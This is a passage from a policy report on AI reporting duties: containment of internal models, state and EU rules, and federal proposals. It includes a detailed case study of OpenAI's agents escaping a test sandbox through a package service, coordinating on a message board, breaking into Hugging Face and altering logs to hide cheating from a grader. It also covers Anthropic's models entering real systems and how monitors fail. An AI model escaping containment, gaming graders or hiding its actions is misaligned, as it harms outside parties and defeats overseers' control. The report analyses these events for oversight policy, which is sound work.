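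The finding also affects how much weight to give evidence from AI models, including safety work such as Claude's review of the August risk report. There is no sign that Claude held anything back, and GPT-6 Astra is a different company's model. But if a model can do worse on safety research without its developer's monitors detecting it, reviewers have reason to check for the same problem in Claude before they rely on its opinion of Anthropic's safety.

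## Reporting on containment and on models used inside the company

AI companies usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them to customers. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives these dates and reports that OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for about six months before its launch.

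A report published at release comes too late to prevent harm from the weeks or months when the company was already using the model internally. An employee could have used the model to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An employee, or the model itself, could have copied the weights out of the company, which no later report can undo. The model could also have sabotaged the company's research, for instance by corrupting the training data for its successor, and this may be hard to detect.

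Internal models can also be more dangerous than the ones customers get. Some staff work with versions that have no safety filters, and a model that helps with research needs access to the company's code, training systems and computing power. Outsiders seldom test these models. If a model greatly speeds up AI research, the company has a reason never to release it, since rivals would benefit too. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may never need a transparency report.

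A report at release is still useful, because release opens a model to millions of people outside the company. A developer also couldn't write a full report on the first day of internal use, because some early use is the safety testing that the report has to describe. But it could run a quick check. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's decision to spend 24 hours testing Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use the model widely. That is a short test for a model that would then work inside the company for weeks, but a developer could send officials the result immediately.

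### What a containment section should describe

SB 53 makes large developers cover containment in their frameworks but doesn't set out what the description must include. The EU's Code and the proposals for internal reporting supply most of the missing detail, and between them they suggest six questions:

- Where does the model run, and what can it reach?
- Who has access to it?
- How does the company protect the weights, and against which attackers?
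- What does the company monitor, and who reviews the alerts?
- What would make the company stop using the model?
- How did the company test each of these measures?

A model that can only answer questions in a chat window can do much less harm than one that can run commands on the training servers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore recommends stating whether a model can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and whether it can widen its own access. It also recommends reporting how much of the code the model writes goes into working systems without human review. Charnock and colleagues suggest a list of forbidden uses, such as letting the model change its own weights or handle customer data unsupervised. After a summer in which agents left their test environments, a general assurance that a model is isolated is much less informative than a list of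 its permissions.

People inside a company also have different levels of access. Some can only query a model, others can train it further, and a few can handle the weights. The company can report roughly how many people, including contractors, have each level of access, and separately how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. These numbers are easy to collect, and they might have shown sooner that Anthropic's contractors were working without its biological weapons filters.

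The weights need separate treatment because anyone who steals them escapes all the other safeguards and can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Companies can protect them with background checks, approval by more than one person for sensitive operations, systems that detect large outgoing transfers, and staff training in recognising manipulation. But a list of defences is of little use unless the company also names the attackers it expects to stop, which the EU's Code requires. Anthropic said in its February risk report that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.

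Companies also lack an agreed standard for judging whether their defences are good enough. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the federal AI testing centre and government-funded research centres agree on security guidelines for model weights and try them out in a government facility. A developer could then tell the public whether it meets the guidelines without disclosing the details of its defences.

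The company should explain what its monitoring systems look for, how often they run and who reviews the results. If one AI model checks another, the company should also report what share of known bad behaviour the monitor flags and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose the agents at Northmoor, the imaginary developer, take a million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it raises about 1,019 alerts a day, of which 19 are real. If Northmoor's staff have time to check 200 alerts at random, they will find about four of the 20 harmful actions. Northmoor could truthfully report that its monitor catches 95% of bad behaviour, but this would badly mislead readers unless it also reported the false alarms and the number of reviewers.

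Leading companies' monitoring has weaknesses. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Earlier that year, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Current state law offers the least guidance on when to stop developing or using a model. SB 53's ten topics include responding to critical incidents, but not the conditions for taking a model out of use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI's August blueprint for a federal law, would require developers to state in their frameworks the conditions for halting development or deployment, and it counts internal use as deployment. A useful entry would name the trigger, the person who decides and the conditions for starting again. Northmoor might write that if a model tries to copy its own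 weights, the head of security will suspend every internal copy that day, and work will resume only after an outside reviewer has examined the logs. Without such a rule, the decision may fall to people under pressure to finish the next model.

A report should also give a test result for each measure, because controls that look sound on paper can fail. In a control evaluation, testers give a model a harmful aim and see whether the company's safeguards stop it. Anthropic also deliberately trains some models to misbehave and checks whether its monitoring detects it. The public version of a report can give the number of attempts and successes, while only officials and auditors receive the methods. If a company has not tested a measure, it should say so.

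### Quarterly summaries and the European rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its precautions before using a model "extensively internally", a phrase the act does not seem to define. The developer must also send quarterly summaries on internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, even for a model it never releases. These summaries can reach the office before a model's release.

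The act specifies little about what these reports must contain. Northmoor could probably comply with one sentence saying that it assessed the risk of sabotage by its internal models and found it low, or with twenty pages covering access counts, monitoring results and incidents.

The public can't make up for this, because the summaries are confidential. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers base public reports on redacted versions of them. This would add little work, but it would be voluntary.

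New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical wording on internal use, and its confidential summaries will also be quarterly. The main difference is that New York's new office can make rules. It could probably require every summary to state, for example, how many people can use a version without filters. Officials could then compare companies, which is very difficult when each company decides what to include.

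In Europe, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model before it goes on the market. The Code of Practice is clearer for the companies that signed it, because its definition of "use" includes a company's own use and its list of risk sources includes a model's ability to automate AI research. But the model report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never have its own report. The AI Office might learn about it only from the development plans in the report on a released model.

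### Two proposals for internal reports

Two papers from the spring of 2026 propose what an internal report should contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, covers two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who abuses their access. For each threat, the company would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

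Evidence of a model's means includes its test scores and the share of programming tasks in the company's codebase that it can complete. Evidence of its motive comes from experiments that give it an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved, and from real incidents, including minor ones. Its opportunity depends on containment. To assess the risk from insiders, the company compares the help its internal models give with the help available from public ones, describes how it vets staff, and counts security violations and the people it has flagged as possible risks.

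The company then argues that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. The paper predicts that arguments about means will weaken as models improve, and that arguments about motive will matter most in the long run. This is worrying because motive is the hardest of the three to measure, and a model can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

A report must also present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, as safety engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. If Northmoor concludes that its monitoring would catch sabotage, it might have to add that it ran the tests on last year's model and that the new model is better at concealment. The requirement partly answers Redwood Research's objection that safety cases encourage one-sided evidence. The company still chooses which counterarguments are strongest, but a reviewer can ask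 why an obvious one is missing. A company that leaves out a recommended kind of evidence must explain why, so that readers can tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

The evidence on insiders would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because details of vetting, access rules and monitoring could help a malicious employee. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into their systems. Keeping such details confidential is sensible, but not everything about insiders should be confined to the annex. A company could safely tell the public which kinds of attacker it does not claim to stop, as Anthropic did in February. The paper also advises companies redacting the public version to remember that a misbehaving AI system might read it.

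Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions instead of an argument. The questions cover four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to them.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
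- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards the company uses and how it has tried to defeat them.
- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, how staff can report problems and how often it revises its rules.

They pick out four priorities for companies that won't answer everything: the behaviour a company monitors and how it would respond, the ways internal models are more capable than public ones, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. The last is especially useful because outsiders can follow it over time. If it fell from 90% to 30% in a year, officials would know that human oversight was shrinking, although they would also need to know how long each review takes.

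The papers differ on which models to cover. Suppose Northmoor produces training data for Northmoor 6 using the same version of Northmoor 5 that its customers use. Charnock and colleagues would want a report, because the model's work shapes future models. The IAPS paper mainly covers systems that are riskier than anything the company has released, so it would probably leave this model out unless Northmoor had given it extra access or removed some safeguards. The broader definition seems better for tracking how far companies have automated research, since a public model can do much of that work. The narrower one focuses reports on the models that outsiders know least about.

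They also treat comparisons with other companies differently. The IAPS approach uses the risk from public AI systems as the baseline, so a reckless release by one company could make every other company's internal models look more acceptable. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company could point to a competitor's weaker governance to excuse its own. Reporting the absolute risk beside the added risk would help with both problems.

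Both papers support scaling a report's depth to the change in risk. The IAPS paper would give a company 14 days to update its report after a new model or incident undermines its earlier argument. Under that rule, officials would have had a report on Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. A quarterly schedule alone could have delayed it until late May. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. They would also require reports of new kinds of sensitive use, even when the earlier safety argument still seems to hold.

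The rule's weakness is that the company judges how much the risk has changed. It could describe a large increase in risk as routine, or miss the combined effect of many small changes. The quarterly report gives it another chance to notice what it missed, but officials may need to check some of these judgments themselves.

### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

Automated research deserves special attention because it could speed up every other danger. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two disclosures from leading laboratories in September 2026 showed AI increasingly building its own next version. Much of the best information about this remains inside the companies, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, so a rapid acceleration could take governments and the public by surprise.

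In October, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this would give Washington a closer look at the process while a White House task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. ARI's August blueprint had already described a detailed scheme of this kind.

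The August scheme borrows from American securities law, which requires listed companies to report every quarter and again soon after major events. A developer would file quarterly figures on the automation of its research and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The filings would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Company estimates, such as how many researchers its models replace, would only supplement them. The scheme would apply to developers that have passed 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whatever their revenue.

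Each filing would also describe human oversight. The company would have to say whether people can and do step in before the AI's work goes into wider use, whether they have enough information to judge its safety, whether they keep material control over its decisions, and whether the volume of work still lets them assess each action properly. Suppose Northmoor's agents propose 5,000 changes a day, and its 20 reviewers each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on a change. They can review 960 changes a day, or 19%, so Northmoor would have to report that it fails the test on volume. Many companies might fail it as automation grows. But ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, so the immediate result would be a warning to officials.

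The rules and proposals differ considerably in how soon officials would hear about a new internal model:

| Rule or proposal | When the company reports | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Every quarter | State AI office |
| EU Code of Practice | When the model goes on the market, with later updates | European AI Office |
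| *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* | Within 14 days of a change that undermines the safety argument, and every quarter | Regulators, with a public summary |
| Charnock and colleagues | After a significant change or 90 days, whichever is sooner | The public, with details for regulators and trusted outsiders |
| ARI's August blueprint | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change in automation | Federal regulator, with limited public summaries |

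One objection to disclosures like these is that they would reveal trade secrets. A sudden shift in computing power might alert competitors to a new model long before its release, and an account of how a company uses its models could reveal a valuable method. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish general summaries, delay sensitive details, and give the rest to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. ARI's scheme would keep most filings confidential and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

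Another objection is that disclosure could intensify the race between companies. If Northmoor learned that a rival had doubled the computing power it gives to automated research, Northmoor might do the same. Confidential filings reduce this risk too, but ARI also wants the government to publish combined figures, and those would cover very few companies. If there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. The government could publish ranges or trends instead. But companies already release some information that could worry a rival. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview.

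These are good reasons not to publish the most detailed figures, but they don't do much to justify withholding them from the government. Checking the figures is a harder problem. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. But that depends on someone being able to discover that the record is wrong, and outsiders can't see most of what happens on a company's servers. Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator could examine a company's internal records itself or send an accredited auditor, and could penalise knowingly false statements.

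ARI (2026) and other organisations want officials to go beyond reading reports. In a September letter to Senate leaders, they called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. Lorica (2026), a sceptic of new rules, asks in the commentary *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough to help develop its successor. Lorica also doubts that anyone can enforce a pause on self-improving AI without first deciding whether, for example, a coding agent that improves a training system counts as self-improvement. A reporting duty can begin before anyone settles these questions, because a company can describe what its coding agents do without deciding whether to call it self-improvement.

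## The Hugging Face breach as a test of reporting duties

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share AI models and data. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

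### From the first warning to the announcement

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could reach an internal service that fetched software packages. They found ways to use it to leave each other messages and get online. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, they first tried this on 8 May. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring alert followed a day later, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after it crashed, then made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back online on 8 July.

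Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach (2026) relays Hugging Face's own findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets that seemed related to test material. It found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

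Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

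### Deadlines that would have been easy to meet

Incident deadlines run from the day a company discovers the event. METR sets out the periods, and the last column shows the deadlines counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Rules | Type of incident | Time allowed | Due date from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | 4 August |
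| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | 30 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 4 August |

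New York and Illinois will also have a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly within about a day, sooner than most of these rules would have required it to notify an official.

The more useful warning came in May. If unauthorised internet access had counted as an incident and the reporting period had started on 26 May, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 29 May and a 15-day deadline on 10 June. Under either deadline, officials would have known about the problem at least a month before the agents reached Hugging Face, so the definition of an incident matters much more here than the length of the deadline.

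### Why California's law did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the event had not met the threshold in SB 53, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. Snow did not go through the definition, but the text in AGORA explains most of the answer. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

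- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The remaining category is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's technical report describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI saw changed the logs that its monitors rely on, and it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. OpenAI could argue that tricking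 a grader does not amount to subverting the developer's controls. But Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI published this evidence, so the state may not have considered it in its decision.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the statute excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. If the agents did deceive OpenAI in the law's sense, the exclusion probably wouldn't protect the company.

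A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to collect a report on every hack at an AI company. That principle is sensible for ordinary break-ins, which reveal little about AI. It fits this case badly because the breach showed that a developer could lose control of its own models for weeks.

The newer state laws probably wouldn't have required a report of the breach either. The New York State Senate's text makes death or bodily injury a condition in the same provisions as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking the definitions in the other two. The 72-hour deadline applies only to events that qualify. New York's office could try to fill the gap with a rule requiring further reports.

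### The European dispute

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September. It is less clear that the AI Act required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. It does not mention breaking into another company's computers. A lawyer could argue that the loss of private code and credentials was serious harm to property, or that it was not, because Hugging Face still had them.

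The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Code is voluntary, so a company could argue that the Code can't create a duty that the act doesn't impose.

The dispute over whether the act covers unreleased models also matters here, because OpenAI never planned to sell the research model that led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others read or copied private data. The legal case for a report may therefore be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model, even though GPT-5.6 Sol did less of the damage.

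If the Code's duty applied, OpenAI would have to follow its first notice to the AI Office with updates at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These would have to cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures, but the public might never see them.

### How the public found out

None of the public information about the breach seems to have been released under an AI reporting law. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the disclosures were voluntary.

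| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 28 July | They had also used four accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May | OpenAI |
| 26 August | About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research |
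| September | Agents had hijacked a German website in May, in an incident linked to OpenAI | Reuters |

Other American laws apply to some hacks. Merken and Scarcella explain that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. These laws protect shareholders and people whose data is at risk, and a company can comply with both kinds of law without explaining how its model got out.

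The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that it covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. They could explain why the agents behaved as they did, but could not establish who at OpenAI knew what in May. California's attorney general might find out through the subpoena of 29 September, but such investigations look for legal violations and may not produce lessons for other developers.

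Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, suggested at the hearing that the state would probably learn more from the voluntary accounts than it would have under SB 53. She was probably right, because a compulsory report can be a few confidential sentences, while OpenAI published more than 30 pages. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. A company whose victim hadn't noticed the attack would have faced much less pressure to disclose it.

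### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. As at OpenAI, the models entered real outside systems while taking cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic's models did not have to escape the test environment, because a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

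Anthropic also discovered these cases differently, through its own reviews of old transcripts. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. That finding makes California's deception category even less likely to apply than in OpenAI's case.

SB 53 also does not require developers to report critical incidents with smaller models, though it encourages them to. Anthropic's witness at the August hearing said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether the law's computing threshold was still right. Even a much broader definition of an incident would have left that case out.

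A configuration mistake is easier to fix than a model that finds unknown flaws in its container, but it may be more common. Another developer could also check for the same mistake in an afternoon if someone told them about it.

### Would an earlier report have helped?

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the test setting as "a highly isolated environment" in which agents could reach only the package service. An impact report written in June could have used the same words in good faith. The description fit the design but was wrong in practice, because agents had already used the service to get online.

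The company's public framework was not a reliable guide either, as the February dispute over its cybersecurity safeguards had shown. In the July tests, OpenAI left out the filters its products use to block hacking, in order to measure the models' full ability. This is a normal reason to remove them, but it made secure containment of the test environment more important. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. A report about those products would have badly understated the risk in the laboratory.

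A containment section explaining how the company had tested each barrier would have been more useful. To write it, someone would have had to ask whether an agent could get out through the package service, and the team that had seen this happen could have answered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The IAPS proposal gives a company 14 days to update its report after an incident undermines the safety argument, so after the events of 26 May, a new report would have been due by 9 June.

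The author could also have warned about the test itself. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers can foresee that a persistent agent with an impossible task may get through a weak barrier, even if nobody can predict which flaw it will find.

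Still, better paperwork would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed some signs and also failed to act on several others. In early July its responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and testing resumed within two days. A published rule for stopping tests might have changed the decision to resume. If OpenAI had promised to suspend such tests until an outsider had checked the repairs, restarting on 7 July would have broken a commitment that California can enforce.

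### Independent investigations and shared lessons

GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also covers events that could have caused harm but didn't. Under either approach, OpenAI's problems in May and June could have been reportable before anyone outside the company was harmed.

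If an incident is serious enough, GovAI would also require an independent investigation. The developer would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that it had done so, and other developers would receive the lessons. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing across the industry. GovAI also wants rules on which data companies must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face in the days when it knew that an agent had attacked it but the public did not know whose agent it was.

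Some lessons would help victims as well as developers. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the California hearing that safety filters on leading commercial models had stopped Hugging Face from using those models to analyse the attack. The company had to use a Chinese model that it could run itself. Other companies would want to know about this limitation before an emergency.

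A reporting duty would need a clear trigger, because officials could otherwise receive too many reports. Agents often look for shortcuts, and OpenAI reviewed millions of test and training runs after the breach. Suppose the agents at Northmoor, the imaginary developer, make 3,000 blocked attempts to get online in three months, get online twice, and once enter a customer's system. Northmoor could report the total number of blocked attempts in its quarterly summary, send a short notice about each escape, and face an outside investigation only for the break-in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes the related point that timely information has to reach the right people.

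Companies also have reason to fear that a candid report will be used as evidence against them. Prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer that had misrepresented its safeguards. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. The protection should cover the report but leave the underlying conduct open to prosecution, so that a company can't escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

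Publishing details of a breach can help attackers, but investigators could manage that risk by first telling the people who can fix the flaw and publishing the method later, or never. OpenAI followed a similar order when it told the maker of the package service about the first flaw on 6 July, weeks before publishing a technical account. Other developers could still learn straight away that agents had escaped through a shared service, and check their own services.

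## Proposals for a United States federal law

Three states have frontier AI laws, but probably none would have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A federal law could require such reports and cover the other 47 states. Two proposals from 2025 would mainly have required developers to publish documents. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted outside testing to be compulsory, and Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block a release.

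### The transparency proposals of 2025

Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a company to publish a standing framework for catastrophic risks, name the executive responsible for it and confirm, before releasing a model, that it had put the framework into practice. With each new model, the company would publish a system card summarising its tests, the results and any precautions the company's framework called for. It could remove trade secrets, confidential business information and details that would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as it briefly identified and justified what it had removed.

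Anthropic wanted to cover only large developers, identified by some combination of computing power, training cost, test results, revenue and research spending. The framework gives no figures, but Anthropic's July 2025 announcement of it gave examples of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The framework counted two kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and serious harm from models that act against the intentions of their developers and users. That leaves out criminals who use a model to hack a hospital, though about a year later Anthropic's chief executive gave cyberattacks as the main evidence that the country needed a stronger law.

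Dean Ball, the critic of impact assessments, wrote a longer bill the same year. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, proposed two public documents:

- A safety and security framework, from any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 36 months. It would cover dangerous capabilities, tests, safeguards, the security of the weights, internal use, and the results that would make the company stop training or withhold a model.
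- A model behaviour specification, from developers with at least 25 million monthly American users if minors might use their products, and from anyone who makes a language model mainly for children. It would set out the model's principles, the rules it must never break and whose instructions it follows in a conflict.

The spending threshold would cover a laboratory with rich investors but little revenue, which California treats as a smaller company. Ball's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's. It includes the theft of unreleased weights even if nobody is hurt, a loss of control that causes only property loss, and the first time a model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds. But the bill doesn't separately require developers to report these incidents to an official. Each developer would instead write its own reporting commitments into its framework.

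Under either plan, officials would have done little except punish companies that broke the rules. Anthropic's plan would have let the attorney general seek penalties for material violations, after giving a company 30 days to fix them. Ball's plan gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, which could also write rules to carry out the publication duties. Neither plan let officials reject a weak threshold. Ball's reason was that ordinary lawsuits over careless conduct work better for a fast-changing technology than licences or fixed rules do. Published frameworks would help victims show that a company had ignored its own thresholds, but victims could sue only after being harmed.

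The plans differed most on state law. Anthropic's had no provision on it. Ball's would have barred states for three years from imposing new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Disclosure includes safety assessments, so the bill would probably have displaced much of California's SB 53. States could still have regulated businesses that use AI and enforced general laws on fraud, contracts and civil rights.

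### Amodei's case for going further

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure had been the right policy but was no longer enough. He starts from the problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while transparency would produce the evidence for a more precise law later. Anthropic therefore supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

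By June he thought the risks had arrived. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would require tests and could keep a dangerous model off the market.

Amodei's own essay supports this claim only for cyber risk, because Claude Mythos Preview had already found and exploited unknown software flaws. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Within weeks, the Hugging Face breach showed that a developer could lose control of its agents and that they could harm an outside company, though not on a catastrophic scale. The evidence on biology and automated research is still less direct. In November, METR still considered the catastrophic risk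 from automated research at Anthropic low.

The evidence also did not arrive the way he had hoped. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview itself, and Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July breach voluntarily. The press uncovered some of the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The state laws have added little public evidence, and California has not yet published its first summary of incident reports.

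A reasonable argument for waiting is that Amodei gave up on disclosure before two of the three laws he supported had taken effect. Another year of reports might show which tests predict real harm. But California's summary will contain anonymised totals, and Congress could not learn from these whether the next model can break into a power grid. More reports also would not settle whether anyone should be able to stop the release of a model that can. The case for a stronger law is therefore good for cyberattacks and for the containment of agents. For biological weapons it depends on a forecast, although waiting for proof of this risk could also lead to the most deaths.

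### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. A qualified third party would have to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests itself, or authorise private organisations to run them and inspect those organisations. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the release. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report safety incidents related to these four risks.

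Suppose the imaginary developer Northmoor plans to release Northmoor 5 on 1 June. Its report shows that the model can break into 46 of 100 simulated company networks. Under the 2025 proposals, officials would learn this when everyone else did, and could act only if Northmoor had broken a publication rule, misled people or ignored its own framework. Under Amodei's plan, an outsider would already have tested the model, and the government could keep it off the market. The government could not block the model over political answers it disliked or job losses it expected, since neither is one of the four risks.

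The plan leaves open whether 46 networks is too many. Amodei refers to "high standards of safety" but does not specify them. Aviation officials can ground an aircraft using detailed technical standards informed by decades of accidents, but no comparable standards exist for AI. If Congress created the power to block models before such standards existed, officials would have very little guidance for judging the first few models, and companies would struggle to know in advance what they had to do.

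Amodei thinks even this law may prove too weak, and that the country may need more aggressive measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He would not write those measures yet.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. It relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would assess the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

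Northmoor could therefore read a federal warning about Northmoor 5, publish it with a paragraph disagreeing with it, and release the model on 1 June. This would still improve on a transparency report, because customers would see an assessment that Northmoor had not written, and a court might later ask why the company had ignored it.

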